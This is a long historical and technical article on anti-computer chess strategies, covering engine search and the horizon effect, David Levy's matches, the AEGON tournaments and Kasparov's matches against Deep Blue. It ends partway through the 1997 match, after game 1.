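# Anti-computer strategies in chess and their decline as engines grew stronger

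## How a chess engine chooses a move and what it can overlook

Anti-computer play means choosing moves because a chess program is likely to handle the resulting position badly, even if other moves would be better against a human. From the late 1970s until 2008, strong players won games this way, mostly by locking the pawns and building up slowly. Nobody does so now in games where both sides start with all their pieces. The Chess.com article *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* reports a broad consensus that the very best humans might get a few draws against the top programs but could not hope to win. It also presents positions that those programs misjudge and people understand quite easily. The old weaknesses may be gone, with only curiosities left, or they may still exist but humans can no longer steer a game towards them. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing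 how a program chooses a move.

### Searching and scoring

A chess engine chooses moves by trying out continuations and scoring the positions they reach. The scheme goes back to Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so with correct play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. In principle, a machine could find out which without any judgement by following every line to the end. Shannon calculated that this is impractical. With about 30 legal moves per position and 40 moves per game, there are some 10^120 lines, and a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

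An engine therefore stops after a certain number of plies (a ply is one move by one side) and estimates. The part that makes the estimate is the evaluation function. Shannon's example comes down to this:

score = (material) − 0.5 × (weak pawns) + 0.1 × (legal moves)

Each bracket stands for White's figure minus Black's. In the material count, a queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king is worth 200, so that checkmate outweighs any other gain. Weak pawns are those that are doubled, backward or isolated. If White has an extra bishop, two fewer pawns, one more doubled pawn and five more legal moves, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +1, an advantage of about one pawn, which is why the scale is usually called "pawn units". The weights of 0.5 for a weak pawn and 0.1 for a legal move were Shannon's rough guesses. Today's engines use a neural network to evaluate positions,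 but it still produces a score for each one.

The engine uses minimax search to choose a move from the scores, assuming that each side will pick what is best for itself. Shannon drew a small tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The tree below has the same results as Shannon's in its last column, but the scores for the individual positions are invented.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | What Black will allow |
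|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +2 | +1 |
| B | −7, 0, +3 | −7 |
| C | +3, −6, +5 | −6 |

Black picks the lowest score in each row and White picks the highest of those, so the engine plays A. The +5 in the bottom row is the highest score, but it doesn't affect the choice because Black would choose a different reply.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Once the engine knows that A is worth +1, it turns to B and finds that the first reply leads to −7. Black can choose that reply, so B can't beat A and the engine skips the other two replies. It rules out C after two replies, so it has scored six positions instead of nine. The saving is much larger in deeper trees. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) puts the average number of moves in a chess position at about 35, so a full search to 10 plies ends in 35^10 positions, nearly 3 quadrillion. If the engine always tries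 the best move first, alpha-beta needs to score only W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1 of them, where W is the number of moves per position and D is the depth in plies. That is about 105 million at 10 plies. Real engines don't order moves perfectly. They also use rules of thumb to discard unpromising moves, so they search some lines far deeper than others.

An engine can misjudge a position if its search stops in the middle of an exchange. If the last ply is White's queen taking Black's, a material count at that point puts White nine points ahead, even though Black is about to recapture. Shannon saw this problem and wanted to score only quiet positions. Engines usually address it with a quiescence search. When the ordinary search ends, the engine examines only captures (some engines add checks and pawn promotions) until the position has settled, and then applies the evaluation function. This takes little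 computation, but it skips quiet moves that trap a piece, because they are not captures.

### A plan beyond the horizon

Suppose an engine that searches 10 plies is playing Black against a human whose plan takes eight moves. The human intends to bring a knight round behind the pawns, double the rooks, push a pawn, and win a bishop on the eighth move. Counting from the engine's turn, the human's moves fall on plies 2, 4, 6 and so on, so the bishop is lost on ply 16. Black has a good defence, which takes six moves to set up.

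| Engine's turn | Plies until the bishop falls | Inside a 10-ply search? | Moves Black still has for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | no | 8 |
| 2 | 14 | no | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | no | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | yes | 5 |

On the first three turns, every line in the search ends before the capture. Material is level in all of them, so the engine chooses on minor differences. It might pick a rook move that adds three legal moves, which is worth 0.3 in Shannon's formula. Starting the defence gains nothing within 10 plies, so the score doesn't favour it. On the fourth turn the search reaches the capture, and the score drops by about three points. By then Black has time for only five of the six moves the defence needs.

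This error is called the horizon effect, and it occurs when the decisive event lies deeper than the engine searches. A 16-ply search would avoid it in this game, but by the formula in Marsland, that search would need to examine about 4.5 trillion positions even with ideal move ordering, about 43,000 times as many as a 10-ply search. At a million positions per second, it would take 52 days instead of under two minutes. Where the position allows it, a human could still respond with a 20-ply plan, which extends beyond even the deeper search.

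The engine would also have reacted on the first turn, with no extra search, if its evaluation function had deducted half a point for an enemy knight on its way to the right square. The human's plan works only if both the search is too short and the evaluation function doesn't account for the preparations. Better hardware allows a deeper search, but fixing the evaluation function takes better chess knowledge, whatever its source.

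Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and former world correspondence chess champion, named the effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973). His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), shows the same problem in real chess, using an ending with only kings and pawns. White wins by walking the king round the edge of the board to attack undefended pawns. The best programs of the day searched 5 plies, too few to reach the point where the walk gains anything. Berliner expected all of them to move the king to the most central square available, because their evaluation functions rewarded that, and then have to move it off again on the next move. Even a poor human player, he wrote, would see that such king moves gain nothing. He wanted a program to work out first where the king would be useful and then look for a path there.

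### Useless delaying moves

An engine can do worse than fail to respond to a distant threat. In Berliner's best-known example, it sacrifices material to push a loss beyond the range of its search. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) retells the example in modern notation, which names each square by a letter and a number. White cannot save the bishop on a4. A black pawn attacks it, and if it retreats to b3, another black pawn advances to c4 and traps it.

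If the program searches 3 plies and then tries captures, it finds that the bishop is lost to the pawn advance after retreating to b3. It then considers pushing a white pawn to e5 to attack a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material is level, so Black does better to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop to b3, which is the third ply. The quiescence search tries Black's captures, but none of them wins the bishop, because the move that traps it is a quiet pawn move. The search therefore scores the line as losing a pawn but saving the bishop.

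On the next turn the threat is still there, so the program gives up a rook for a bishop, which again pushes the loss of the trapped bishop beyond its 3-ply search. White is now down a pawn and the difference between a rook and a bishop, three points in all, and will still lose the trapped bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a comfortable lead into a hopeless position. Marsland gives an example with a deeper search, in which Black is bound to lose the queen but an 8-ply search can miss this by putting four pawns, one after another, in the attacking bishop's path.

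People soon learned to provoke this. In 1983 Friedel tried a position on the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer, in which White could capture a knight stuck in the corner. The capture loses because it gives Black's king time to help its pawns advance. Friedel instead moved his king away, an anti-computer move that would have made no sense against a person. The computer, playing on one of its lower levels, gave up two pawns to postpone the capture that White had just declined, and the game was a draw.

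Berliner held that searching deeper would never adequately cure the horizon effect. One program of the time checked its intended line 2 plies further, which exposed threats that needed one more move but not threats that needed two. He also argued in 1973 that programs built like the best ones of the day could not be extended to master strength. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon's Belle, which relied on special hardware to search deeper, proved him wrong by earning a US master rating in 1983. Marsland took Belle's results as perhaps the best evidence that depth more than makes up for missing knowledge, but in 1991 he still listed the horizon effect as an unresolved defect that all programs showed. The old examples, at least, no longer cause trouble. In one of Friedel's other positions, many programs of 1983 threw away a simple win to save a rook, but in 2020 an engine in a web browser handled it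 easily with a thousandth of a second per move.

### Closed and open positions

In a closed position the pawns block one another and leave few open lines. Chess.com's guide *Closed Game* recommends slower plans and long manoeuvres for such positions, and a fixed-depth search handles these worst. A knight that could cross an open board in two moves may need five to get round a pawn chain, which adds 6 plies to the plan. There are few captures, so the quiescence search has almost nothing to examine. Since little changes within the search depth, most moves get nearly the same score, and the engine chooses between them on trivial differences.

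Berliner described another fault, the opposite of the delaying moves, in which the program takes an advantage too early. In his example, White can open a file (a column of the board) for the rooks at any moment, and Black can't prevent it. A strong player first puts the rooks behind the pawn, then opens the file. A 3-ply program opens it at once, because control of an open file adds to the score and the program doesn't search far enough to find the better version. Black then brings a rook to the same file, and White loses most of its advantage. This fault is harmful in blocked positions, where so much depends on when to open the game.

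These complaints continued until at least 2017, when the newspaper Business Standard named slow build-ups behind locked pawn chains as the real weakness of engines. This was the newspaper's judgement rather than a measured result, and its example was the King's Indian Defence, an opening in which the two players attack on opposite wings.

Open positions favour the engine because checks and captures leave the opponent few sensible replies. The engine can search these lines deeply with little computation, and its quiescence search covers the moves that matter. A program also does not get tired and leave a piece hanging. Early programs could still miss tactics. Berliner's thesis includes a 19-ply mating attack by a former world champion, far beyond the reach of a 5-ply search. But most tactical sequences are much shorter, and each extra ply of search left fewer that a human could use to beat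 an engine.

An opening book is a stored list of opening moves that the engine plays without calculating. It covers the phase of the game in which a move's benefits take longest to appear. Shannon proposed a book of perhaps a few hundred lines. Opponents tried to exploit such books in two ways. A player can make an odd early move that isn't in the book, which forces the engine to calculate, or can count on the engine to follow its book and prepare against those moves. Shannon foresaw a more general form of the second problem, in which a player who has beaten the machine once can keep winning the same game because the machine always makes the same move in the same position. He proposed letting the machine choose at random between moves with nearly equal scores.

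Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A fortress is a position in which the weaker side can hold a draw despite a large material deficit because the opponent cannot break through. Fortresses are difficult for engines because the evaluation function counts the extra material as a big advantage, every line in the search ends with that material still on the board, and the fifty-move rule takes effect only after 100 plies.

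### Exploitability

It is easy to slide from "this engine misjudges some positions" to "this engine can be beaten". Game theory has a measure for the second, called exploitability: how much the best possible opponent of a fixed player would score beyond the result of perfect play by both sides. Fujii (2023), in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values*, defines it this way for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For an engine E:

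exploitability of E = (highest expected score any opponent can get against E) − (value of the game)

If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and chess is a draw with perfect play, as Shannon thought master games suggested, then the value of the game is ½. If even the best opponent can only draw with E, then E's exploitability is 0. If the best opponent wins one game in ten and draws the rest, that opponent's expected score is 0.55 and E's exploitability is 0.05. An engine that some opponent could beat every time has the maximum exploitability, ½.

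"Best opponent" here means the best possible opponent, which may know the engine's program completely and play moves that would lose to anyone else. The measure also ignores how hard such an opponent is to find. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are therefore equally exploitable. Calculating exploitability exactly would require searching the whole game tree, which is infeasible in chess.

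The Elo rating, the number people usually quote for an engine's strength, measures something else. It predicts average results between two players from the difference in their ratings. The formula, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of B − Elo of A)/400))

where p is A's chance of beating B. (In chess, with its draws, it is better to read p as A's expected score.) A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and 400 points about 0.91. The ratings come from games against whoever happens to be in the pool, and the system assumes that if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C. As *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes, the assumption can fail, and in rock-paper-scissors the ratings carry no information at all. A sound opponent may not expose a weakness either. Timbers and colleagues mention the player who always chooses rock: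 an opponent who picks at random, which is perfect play in that game, only breaks even against it.

A program can have the highest Elo rating among those tested and still lose nearly every game to an opponent trained to beat it. *VGC-Bench* (2025) took the top-rated program for competitive Pokémon battles in each of four settings and trained a new opponent solely to beat it. After 3 million training steps, that opponent won about 100% of the games in all four settings. Pokémon has hidden information and chess doesn't, so this result isn't evidence about chess engines. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that in hidden-information games, tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle programs.

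A wrong score for a position is a separate problem, and it may not affect the result, because minimax only compares scores. If an engine rates every available move at +5 in a drawn position, it still has to play one of them, and the game is still a draw. Business Standard reported in 2017 that engines often misjudged fortresses yet found the best moves for both sides. The error matters when it changes the engine's choice, for example when the engine passes up a true win that it scores at +2 for a drawn fortress that it scores at +5. Even then, an opponent benefits only by steering the engine into such a position from the normal starting position, against strong moves throughout.

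## David Levy's matches and the AEGON tournaments, 1978 to 1997

David Levy pioneered anti-computer play to win a bet. In August 1968, Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and leading artificial intelligence researcher, in a friendly game at a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy told him that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy and Newborn (1982) recount in *The Levy Bet* that Levy offered to bet £500 against this prediction and that their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side.

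The stake was more than half of Levy's annual pay at the time, which he recalled as £895 in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Two more computer scientists later joined the bet and Michie raised his share, which brought the total to £1,250.

### "Do nothing"

Levy's method exploited the horizon effect. He first checked each move for tactical tricks of three, five or perhaps seven moves. If the move was safe, he could pursue a plan too long for the program's search to cover. Many of his moves seemed to have no purpose. Meanwhile, the program played for the current position and occasionally created a slight weakness or moved a piece away from an area that Levy meant to enter much later.

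Michie gave the method its best-known description, which Keene quotes in *Computer slayer* (1989) from a paper then forthcoming. Levy's motto was "do nothing — but do it very well". He aimed for blocked positions with no tactics and waited for the machine to drift into one that was strategically lost. Michie added that the style did not work against human masters, and warned that a stronger player with less experience of computers might lose patience, try some tactics and get lost in the complications.

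### The 1978 match with Chess 4.7

At the end of the ten years, Levy played Chess 4.7, which David Slate and Larry Atkin had written at Northwestern University. It ran on a CDC Cyber 176, one of the most powerful computers of the day. The match took place in Toronto in August and September 1978, and Levy won 3½ to 1½, which made the sixth game unnecessary. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* gives all the moves.

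Levy's waiting method was safe only if he checked the tactics properly, and it nearly failed in game 1. He later admitted that he had overdone the waiting. He retreated a knight to the back rank on move 9, and on move 12 the program gave up a knight to break open the pawns in front of his king. The program came out ahead on material, and Levy had to defend until move 64 for a draw.

Game 3 went much better. Levy remembered aiming for a favourable kind of endgame from the start of one game, and this one fits his description best. He had no pawn on the b-file, so his rooks could attack along it. On move 12 the program attacked Levy's queen by pushing a pawn to b5. The queen retreated, but the pawn remained on b5 as a target. Levy brought a rook and then the queen to the b-file, exchanged queens on move 19, doubled his rooks and advanced his a-pawn against the weak pawn. On move 30, 35 plies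 after the program had pushed its pawn, one of his rooks broke through to b6.

The key position came four moves later. Each side had two rooks, a knight and four pawns, so counting material did not reveal the danger. No black pawn could stop Levy's pawn on c4, which was four moves from becoming a queen. The program used its knight's next four moves to bring it to e4, where it helped win a pawn. By then Levy's c-pawn was one step from promotion, and the program lost on move 42.

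After three games Levy led 2½ to ½ and decided to try sharp tactical chess. In game 4 he offered a pawn on his second move, in an opening he called unsound. He recalled that the position became very sharp and that the program "just killed" him, but the recorded moves show a quieter game. The players exchanged queens on move 8, with Levy a pawn down, and the program won a long endgame on move 55. It could evidently make good use of an extra pawn against a master. In game 5 Levy returned to his slow plans and won the match.

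Levy tried another sharp opening in February 1979, in a televised game against the next version, Chess 4.8. He gave up a knight on move 5 and drew after 89 moves. Across the six games, he scored half a point in the two where he gave up material in the opening and 3½ points in the other four. The difference is in the direction he predicted, but six games is a very small sample.

Levy was also the better player. By the Elo formula, a score of 70% corresponds to a lead of about 150 points, and Levy estimated the real gap at 200 or more because he had taken an unnecessary risk in game 4. A player that much stronger should win a short match with most styles of play, so the result doesn't show how much his anti-computer method added. The moves of game 3 are better evidence, since they show the program creating a weakness and failing to respond to a plan to attack it.

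McCarthy sent his cheque with a friendly letter. He wrote that he had expected Levy to lose to an intelligent program, and was sorry that all the real progress had come from programs that examined huge numbers of positions in a fairly dumb way.

### Cray Blitz and Deep Thought

Levy then bet $1,000 that he would remain unbeaten for another five years. In 1984 he played Cray Blitz, which had won the world computer championship the year before on a Cray X-MP supercomputer. Levy had retired from competitive chess, so he trained with Danny Kopec, another International Master (the title below grandmaster). They developed the do-nothing strategy further and played many fast games to sharpen Levy's tactics. He won 4–0, although he later thought one of the points might have been a forfeit after a hardware fault.

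The next serious opponent was Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, which ran on purpose-built chess hardware from Carnegie Mellon University. Michie put its speed at over 700,000 positions a second. In late 1988 it defeated the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game. About a month later Dominic Lawson, a former county player, played it in a 30-minute game after Levy had briefed him for about an hour. Michie reported that the do-nothing policy at first made Deep Thought play so poorly that it was in extreme danger, but Lawson ran short of time and lost.

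Levy himself did worse. He met Deep Thought in London on 12 and 13 December 1989 and lost all four games. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* gives the moves, and in three of the games the position did not stay closed for long:

- In game 1 Deep Thought opened the centre with a pawn advance on move 11. By move 17 Levy was a pawn down, and he could no longer castle his king to safety.
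- In game 3 Levy had lost a bishop for two pawns by move 11, and he resigned on move 22.
- In game 4 he put a knight on the edge of the board, and a pawn trapped it there on move 23.

Game 2 was much closer to what Levy wanted. The central pawns locked, leaving only one open file, and the players exchanged queens on move 23. Deep Thought still showed some of the aimlessness that Levy had exploited in the past, moving a rook from c2 to c5 and straight back, but Levy found no way to use the two moves this gave him. After all the rooks were exchanged, Deep Thought won with a knight and a pawn that shut in his king.

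Levy's explanation was that the program "could just see too much". The formula in Marsland for a search with perfect move ordering gives a rough estimate of how much deeper Deep Thought could search than the 1978 program. An earlier version of the 1978 program, on a similar computer, examined fewer than 1,500 positions a second. At three minutes a move, that is at most 270,000 positions, enough for a full search to 6 plies but not 7. Deep Thought could examine about 126 million in the same time, enough for 10 plies but not 11.

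In game 3 of 1978, 35 plies separated the weakening pawn move from the rook's breakthrough, so searching four plies deeper would not have revealed the plan. But Levy also had to avoid every tactical mistake while his plan developed, and a program searching 10 plies can punish many mistakes that one searching 6 plies misses. Few opponents could survive long enough to carry out a long plan, so the faster machine could win even if it remained poor at long plans itself.

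By itself, the match is weak evidence for this explanation because too much else had changed. Levy hadn't played seriously for more than ten years, and the Wiki attributes the defeat to his many blunders. Deep Thought's programmers had added 30 new terms to its evaluation function before the match. The computer was also the stronger player this time, and Levy had expected to lose 4–0.

A game from 1991 suggests that computers still played closed positions badly after Levy's last match. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) gives the moves of an exhibition game in Sydney between Deep Thought and the Australian master Darryl Johansen, who closed the centre on move 7 because he knew of this weakness. Black's only active plan was to advance the f-pawn, and Deep Thought never found it. Between moves 17 and 20 it moved one knight out and back, then did the same with the other. Meanwhile,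 Johansen built an attack on the opposite wing, and he won in 37 moves. He was a much more active player at the time than Levy had been in 1989, and his rating was about 100 points higher than Levy's at the 1978 match.

### The AEGON tournaments

Single matches depend heavily on one person's form. The AEGON tournaments in The Hague, named after their sponsor, an insurance company, offer a broader record. Every year from 1986 to 1997, equal numbers of humans and programs took part, and humans played only against programs. According to an account quoted in Chess for All Ages (2015), the early fields consisted almost entirely of local players and specialists in anti-computer chess, and masters and grandmasters joined later.

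| Year | Players per side | Human points | Program points | Human share | Top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 11 | 41½ | 35½ | 54% | Fred van der Vliet, 6 |
| 1987 | 13 | 39½ | 38½ | 51% | Martin Voorn, 6 |
| 1988 | 16 | 53 | 43 | 55% | Lex Jongsma, 6 |
| 1989 | 16 | 57½ | 23 | 71% | Ad van den Berg, 5 |
| 1990 | 14 | 47 | 37 | 56% | Hitech (program), 5 |
| 1991 | 20 | 74 | 46 | 62% | John van der Wiel, 6 |
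| 1992 | 24 | 84 | 60 | 58% | David Bronstein, 6 |
| 1993 | 32 | 93½ | 98½ | 49% | Bronstein and John Nunn, 5½ |
| 1994 | 38 | 114 | 114 | 50% | Larry Christiansen, 5½ |
| 1995 | 48 | 132 | 155 | 46% | Van der Wiel, 5½ |
| 1996 | 50 | 137½ | 162½ | 46% | Yasser Seirawan, 6 |
| 1997 | 50 | 148½ | 151½ | 49.5% | Yona Kosashvili, 6 |

The AEGON tournament had seven rounds in 1986, five in 1989 and six in the other years. The published totals for 1989 and 1995 are off by half a point and one point, respectively. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Aegon 1989* gives the same 1989 score as the table.

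The humans won every year up to 1992 and never again, though they tied in 1994. The decline was not smooth, as they did far better in 1989 than in 1987 and recovered some ground in 1997. Müller and Schaeffer warn that the tournaments were not a valid scientific experiment, because the entrants on both sides varied too much from year to year. The human field became stronger, so the totals probably understate how much the programs improved. It also changed from local specialists to titled players, some of whom had little practice against computers, so the humans' declining results don't show that the specialists' methods had stopped working.

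In the newsgroup post *AEGON IS UNFAIR!*, Uski (1996) complained that some programs ran on two or three machines while others had only one. Entering a good program three times raises the computers' total even if programs in general have not improved.

### Specialists and their methods

David Bronstein, who played for the world championship in 1951, is the clearest case of a player who learned to beat programs. At his first AEGON, in 1990, he won four games and lost two, one of them to Hitech, a program from Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon. In 1992 and 1993, in his late sixties, he scored a combined 11½ out of 12.

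Bronstein accepted the usual view that dull, closed positions were the best way to beat machines, but he preferred to complicate the game. He would give up a pawn or so, which raised the program's score, and he found that it then tended to play overoptimistic moves while he attacked its king. Unlike Levy, who used the limits of the search, Bronstein mainly targeted the evaluation function, which gave too much weight to material.

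Bronstein's win over Hitech in 1993 shows a related fault. On move 30 Hitech captured a pawn on c4 with a rook, leaving the material level. But the rook was trapped, so it was worth much less than the five points it gets in an ordinary material count. Bronstein won ten moves later. Müller and Schaeffer list trapped pieces among the typical weaknesses of programs in this period, along with closed positions, many endgames and sacrifices for a lasting advantage.

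John van der Wiel, a Dutch grandmaster who won the event twice, stayed closer to Levy's style. Against the program Hiarcs in 1995, he kept the centre closed and slowly moved a knight from a6 to c6 by way of b8. On move 20 Hiarcs captured a pawn on h6, once again taking an immediate gain that made a slower plan against it possible. The capture opened a file towards Hiarcs's king, and by move 23 both of Van der Wiel's rooks were on it. Hiarcs lost in 35 moves.

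Such successes continued to the end of the series. Seirawan in 1996 and Kosashvili in 1997 each won all six games, although the programs outscored the humans as a group in both years. Luck could explain one perfect score in a field of 50. If every game were a coin toss with no draws, at least one of the 50 humans would win all six more than half the time. Luck is a much poorer explanation for Bronstein's results in two consecutive years.

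By then the standard anti-computer strategies had also become unreliable. Zsuzsa Polgar, soon to be women's world champion, exchanged queens early against MChess Pro in 1995, but the program outplayed her in the endgame. At the 1994 Harvard Cup, an American contest between grandmasters and programs, Alexander Shabalov played an unusual second move to get WChess out of its opening book. WChess gave up a pawn for good positional reasons and won. Joel Benjamin, who had long been unbeaten by programs in the event, steered WChess into an endgame he expected it to misplay, but only drew.

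### Faster machines and better programs

The Harvard Cup is easier to interpret than AEGON because its human players were always strong grandmasters. The grandmasters won every Cup, but the programs' share of the points rose from 16% in 1989 to 39% in 1994, then fell to 35% in 1995. Games were fast, with 25 minutes for each side.

In 1989 the computer team included Hitech, Deep Thought and Deep Thought's predecessor ChipTest, all with special hardware. The later teams consisted mostly of commercial programs on ordinary microcomputers, yet they scored better, which suggests that programming mattered a great deal. Programmers refined the rules for when to search a line more or less deeply, added knowledge about particular kinds of endgame and common middlegame patterns, and used computers to prepare openings that suited their programs. But microcomputers also became faster in those years, and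 the human players varied.

In 1989 the chess historian Edward Winter asked in *Chess and Computers* whether programmers would teach computers to judge long-term plans or whether computers would calculate so well that their failure to plan hardly mattered. Deep Thought's defeat of Levy looks like an example of the second, but programmers were also making progress on the first. In 1993 Larsen won a match against an early version of Deep Blue. In the game he won, he exchanged all its knights, leaving it with two bishops in a position too closed for them. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chips, thought this should not have worked if the program had contained an explicit instruction to exchange some pawns and give the bishops more room.

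Neither Levy's matches nor the AEGON results can separate these two causes, since no one played the same humans against a new program on an old computer, or an old program on a new one. The causes also affect each other. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, points out that every extra term in an evaluation function takes time to calculate, which leaves less time for search. Hardware that calculates many terms at once shortens this calculation, so a faster machine can also use more chess knowledge.

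## Garry Kasparov against Deep Blue, 1996 and 1997

Garry Kasparov, world champion since 1985, played two six-game matches against Deep Blue, IBM's successor to Deep Thought. He won the first 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996 and lost the second 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997. In 1996 he turned to anti-computer play after losing the first game, and won the match with it. In 1997 he planned it in advance, but by his own account it worked in only one game.

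| Game | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deep Blue won | Kasparov won |
| 2 | Kasparov won | Deep Blue won |
| 3 | draw | draw |
| 4 | draw | draw |
| 5 | Kasparov won | draw |
| 6 | Kasparov won | Deep Blue won |

Before the matches, Kasparov had little fear of computers. In 1989 he easily beat Deep Thought in two fast games, and Winter quotes an interview from that year in which Kasparov said no machine would ever beat him.

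### Speed and depth

Deep Blue ran on an IBM supercomputer with chips that Feng-hsiung Hsu had designed solely for chess. The 1997 machine had 480 of these chips (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*), spread across 30 ordinary computers with 16 chips each (Newborn, 2011, *Beyond Deep Blue*). The chips did much of the evaluation as well as the searching.

The 1996 machine examined about 100 million positions a second. Horgan, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, interviewed the designers three weeks after the first match. Their manager, Chung-Jen Tan, said that the machine looked at all possible moves up to 12 plies and followed some lines further. Marsland's formula for a search with perfect move ordering gives the same depth for a three-minute search, in which the machine could examine 18 billion positions. A full 12-ply search needs at least 3.7 billion, and a 13-ply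 search needs 66 billion.

The 1997 machine was about twice as fast as the 1996 one. It could search 36 billion positions in three minutes, still too few to complete a 13th ply. The extra speed let it follow more of the long forcing lines, and Newborn uses a rule of thumb that doubling the speed adds about 100 rating points. But neither machine could search deep enough to cover a quiet plan that took 20 plies.

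### How Kasparov adapted in 1996

Kasparov let the first game of 1996 become an open tactical fight. On move 23 Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could simply take it. Kasparov recalled in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he was stunned, because the push damaged his pawn structure and exposed his king, and he believed that computers could not judge such long-term gains. He later learned that the machine had calculated far enough ahead to win the pawn back. It did so six plies after giving it up, well within its search range. Kasparov then attacked Deep Blue's king and threatened checkmate on the next move, but Deep Blue stayed one move ahead of him and he resigned on move 37.

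The explanation reassured Kasparov, because a machine that had calculated the sacrifice still had the old weaknesses. He set out to give it nothing concrete to calculate, because with no material to win and no king to attack, he wrote, the computer "drifts planlessly and gets into trouble". At one point he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. This would not have troubled a human opponent, but Deep Blue could no longer use its stored games and failed to find a good plan.

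The drifting is easy to see in game 5. On move 23 the position was roughly level and Kasparov offered a draw. Deep Blue's team was still discussing the offer when the machine moved, and this counted as declining it. Over the next four moves Deep Blue shifted its queen to c3, then to e3, then back to c3, while Kasparov improved his position. He won in 47 moves.

In Game 6, Kasparov slowly restricted Deep Blue's pieces in a closed position. Newborn gives all the moves. On move 20 Kasparov pushed his a-pawn one square instead of sacrificing a bishop for a strong attack that would have opened the board. Over the next ten moves he advanced his queenside pawns, gaining space each time, until a pawn reached b6 and attacked a bishop on c7. The bishop retreated to b8, next to a rook that Deep Blue had moved to a8 two moves earlier. Neither piece moved again, because White's pawns guarded every square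 they could go to.

The pawn reached b6 20 plies after the quiet pawn move, eight plies beyond the depth of Deep Blue's full search. The material count did not show the danger either, since each side had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and seven pawns after the exchanges on move 36. Yet two annotators whom Newborn cites, Michael Khodarkovsky and Leonid Shamkovich, thought that Black should already have resigned because it was in effect playing without a rook, though Deep Blue lasted until move 43.

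Kasparov thought his biggest advantage was that he could work out the machine's priorities and adjust to them, while it could not do the same with him. Its programmers could have adjusted it between games, but Murray Campbell, one of the designers, told Horgan that they were very cautious about this because they had no time to test changes properly.

### What IBM changed

IBM hired Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster who was an expert in beating computers, and he began working full-time on Deep Blue's chess knowledge in August 1996. Müller and Schaeffer give his record at the Harvard Cup before 1995 as 14 wins, five draws and no losses. He could recognise the positions in which programs went wrong because he had spent years steering them into such positions. Three more grandmasters, Miguel Illescas, Nick DeFirmian and John Fedorowicz, played practice games against Deep Blue and helped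 with its opening book.

Hsu also made major revisions to the chess chip. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, judged that the biggest advance was in the evaluation function, where the team had worked hard on the kinds of positions that computers were known to play badly. Gerry Tesauro, an IBM researcher whose neural network program played backgammon about as well as the best humans, helped tune the evaluation function. Newborn puts less weight on the changes, writing that most of the code stayed the same and that the program's style of play was much as before, with somewhat better positional judgement and a faster search.

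Kasparov had almost no chance to study the new Deep Blue before the 1997 match. He asked for the games it had played since the Philadelphia match, and the team replied that there were only practice games against its own grandmasters. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had played exhibitions around the country, but the new machine had played no public games. IBM had the games from Kasparov's whole career.

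### Leaving the opening book

Kasparov prepared for the 1997 match as he would for a match against any computer. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, an essay published in Time two weeks after the match, he described his plan as the conventional wisdom of the day. He would avoid early confrontations, manoeuvre slowly until the machine made positional mistakes, and then make no tactical errors when the game reached its critical stage.

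Kasparov chose his openings accordingly. In game 3 he began with 1.d3, the Mieses Opening, which moves the queen's pawn one square. Strong players almost never start this way because it does little to claim the centre, but it avoids the lines that an opening book covers in depth. Kasparov expected Deep Blue to play the opening poorly if it had to find the moves itself. This was reasonable, since the benefits of opening moves take so long to appear.

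Moves that took the computer out of its opening book also took Kasparov out of his own preparation. He later wrote of these games that while playing anti-computer chess he "was also playing anti-Kasparov chess". He had spent his career preparing openings in great depth, which was one of his main strengths against other grandmasters, and he was at his best in active positions where he held the initiative. Against Deep Blue, he was playing quiet moves in positions he had never studied for a match.

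Anti-computer play hurt Kasparov more with Black, because White already has the advantage of the first move and a passive reply adds to it. In game 4 he chose an opening he had never played in a tournament and got a cramped position. Schaeffer and Plaat report one commentator's observation that his openings with Black were favourites of his rival Anatoly Karpov. Kasparov had studied them closely, but mostly to beat them with White. Both of his losses came in such openings.

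### Game 1: the plan works

In the first game Kasparov assumed, correctly, that the machine would waste time in a quiet position and overvalue material. He built up a small advantage behind his own lines, and according to Schaeffer and Plaat none of his pieces crossed the fourth rank in the whole game. Deep Blue made a couple of pointless moves and then suddenly opened the position. Kasparov, who had foreseen the complications, gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, after which Deep Blue's pieces had no good squares and his two advanced pawns decided the game.

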